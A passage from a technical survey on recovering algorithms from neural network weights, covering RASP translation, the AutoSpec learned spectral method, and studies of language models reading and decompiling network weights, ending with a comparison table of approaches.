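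The researchers accept a program if it reproduces the network's top choices at every scored position for at least 90% of inputs, so an accepted program can still differ from the network on up to one input in ten. Part of the simplification is a kind of retraining, because it fits the gates, the normalisation constants and some of the functions to the network's output. But the simplification starts from an exact translation of the trained weights, so it is less likely to produce an algorithm the network doesn't use than training a new network would be. Comparing intermediate variables as well as outputs would give stronger evidence that the program and the network use the same algorithm.

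The method has worked on networks with one to four layers and inputs from a small alphabet. An EAGLE network takes real numbers rather than symbols as input, so its variables would have to be blocks of the matrix.

### Fixing the form and learning the coefficients

An extraction can also fail halfway, with a clear form for the update but no rule for its constants. One can then keep the form and train a network to supply the constants. AutoSpec, which Liu and colleagues present in *Learning to Discover Iterative Spectral Algorithms*, uses a fixed form from the start. For a symmetric matrix X, each step updates three quantities:

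P ← P + ρR

Q ← R

R ← γP + ηQ + αR + βXR.

All right-hand sides use the old values. Q stores the previous value of R, much as the heavy-ball method stores its previous estimate, and P accumulates a weighted sum. The neural network computes five coefficients for each step from the eigenvalue estimates mentioned earlier. Chebyshev's method is one of the special cases.

The quality of the result depends only on the eigenvalues of X, so Liu and colleagues could train on diagonal matrices, which are just lists of eigenvalues. The training matrices had up to about 1,000 rows, while the real matrices in the tests had between 468 and 1.6 million. For linear systems, AutoSpec produced a polynomial preconditioner of degree 11 for conjugate gradients. It cut the number of iterations roughly tenfold on some matrices, after a preparatory stage that took about as much computation as 50 iterations.

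The reduction in iterations is less impressive when measured in multiplications by X, because a polynomial of degree 11 requires 12 of them per iteration instead of one. In exact arithmetic, plain conjugate gradients already finds the best answer, by its own measure of error, that a given number of these multiplications can reach, so no polynomial preconditioner can reduce the number it needs. AutoSpec can still save time when other parts of an iteration, such as communication between processors, take longer than the multiplications, and Liu and colleagues limit their claim about running time to such cases.

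The coefficients that the network produces are the algorithm, so faithfulness is not a problem. But nobody has to read the network's weights to run the algorithm, and how the network chooses the coefficients remains unexplained. The fixed form also limits which algorithms the method can produce. Each step raises the degree of the polynomial by one, so the tested version could not have produced EAGLE, which roughly triples the degree. The tests cover only symmetric positive definite matrices, and performance can drop if a matrix's eigenvalues are spread differently from those in training.

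### Giving the weights to a language model

The newest alternative is to give the weights to a general-purpose language model and ask what they compute. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as text. Without tools, the model correctly identified the game as Breakout and stated 99% confidence.

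Naming the game a network was trained on is much easier than recovering the algorithm. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, confirmed that Astra could name games from trained weights, and that its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights. They then trained networks on three games of their own design. Astra recovered where things were on the board, which a heat map of the first layer also shows, but mostly missed how the games worked.

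Language models did far better on a network that Astra had written, in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to each turn the network into a Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also described the same mechanism, in which two units track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land.

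Nearly all the weights of a network trained to play the same game are non-zero, with a median size of 0.08, compared with 10 for the non-zero weights in the written network. Turning the written network back into code is therefore more like decompiling a program than reading a trained network.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found the same divide on a much larger set of problems. They let Astra use Python and run each network up to 50 times. Astra solved 83% of 1,461 problems, including all 478 whose weights a program had constructed, and 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights.

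One set of networks contained six counters, and Astra had to work out how many steps each output would take to repeat. The answer could exceed 10¹³, but a single run showed only 1,024 steps. Astra solved all 20 problems without running a network, by reading each counter's period from the weights and combining the periods using the Chinese remainder theorem. In another task, it used the variances stored in a normalisation layer to reconstruct the covariance of the training images. A similar calculation could help with numerical networks whose weights depend on the training data.

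Many of Astra's failures came from assumptions it hadn't checked. On problems that depended on unseen data, it failed 41% of the time when it never ran the network and 20% when it ran the network at least once, though the two groups contained different problems. Newer models are improving quickly. On 30 problems from tasks that were hard for Astra, it solved 13 and its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 29. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had picked the problems on which Astra did worst.

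A language model asked to interpret weights may guess from prior knowledge, and the guess can look like an analysis. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 about 125,000 weights of image classifiers, without tools. It correctly inferred from stored averages that one network had been trained for only about three steps, but it described a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images as a classifier of animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the output classes in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs, the model still found which outputs belonged together. However, it named them according to the usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once.

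For a numerical network, the equivalent mistake would be to recognise a regression task and answer "gradient descent". One control is to build a network by hand with an unusual rule, such as EAGLE with the wrong sign in one block, and see whether the model finds the change. The files should contain only the weights. In early versions of some of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's tasks, Astra recovered the random seed behind the initial weights on 15 of 25 attempts, which could reveal the answer without any understanding of the network.

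Tools matter because the work requires computing with the weights as well as reading them. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with three billion parameters to predict the outputs of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. When the language model had to compute a whole feed-forward block in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which is achievable without using that block's weights. When it did one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code combined the results, accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a study of clinical prediction networks, gives language models a calculator to separate access to the weights from the ability to compute with them.

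If a network is suspected of implementing a solver, a sensible approach is to give a language model the products W_QK and W_VP and a Python environment, and ask it for an update rule that contains no trained matrices. The proposed rule is a hypothesis, and whether it matches the network's states at each layer matters much more than how the language model arrived at it.

### Choosing an approach

The approaches differ in the kind of network they explain, the kind of algorithm they produce and the way researchers check the result.

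| Approach | Is the network an ordinary one? | Result | Check of faithfulness | Size so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading update rules directly | No, attention layers only | Numerical rule | Predictions and, for EAGLE, states after each layer | Up to 30 layers, about 20 columns |
| Sparse training | No, trained with most weights at zero | Circuit, usually for a symbolic task | Delete the circuit, or freeze everything else | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
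| Discrete Transformer | No, special architecture | Symbolic program, sometimes with continuous quantities | Accuracy of the program on test data | Small networks for short formulas |
| Translation into RASP | Yes, in the style of GPT-2 | Symbolic program | Same outputs on at least 90% of inputs | One to four layers, 16 to 256 columns |
| AutoSpec | No, built around a fixed recurrence | Numerical coefficients | None needed, since the coefficients are the algorithm | Matrices with up to 1.6 million rows |
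| Language model reading weights | Either | Description or program | Compare the program with the network, and shuffle weights or labels | Exact for 20,486 written weights, unreliable for about 125,000 trained ones |

The sizes are not directly comparable. The sparse models are by far the largest, but each circuit explains only one narrow task, whereas EAGLE describes everything its network does. AutoSpec's figure of 1.6 million rows is the size of a problem it solved, not of an explained network.

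None of these approaches has yet recovered a numerical update rule from an ordinary transformer with feed-forward layers and normalisation. Reading such rules directly from the weights has so far worked only on small attention-only models. When this fails on a numerical task, the best next step is probably to retrain in a simpler architecture or with a symmetry intervention, because the result can still be a numerical rule. Translation into RASP is a better choice if the task involves symbols and the goal is to explain the original network. If the goal is a fast solver and not an explanation, fixing the form of the update rule and learning only its coefficients avoids the problem.
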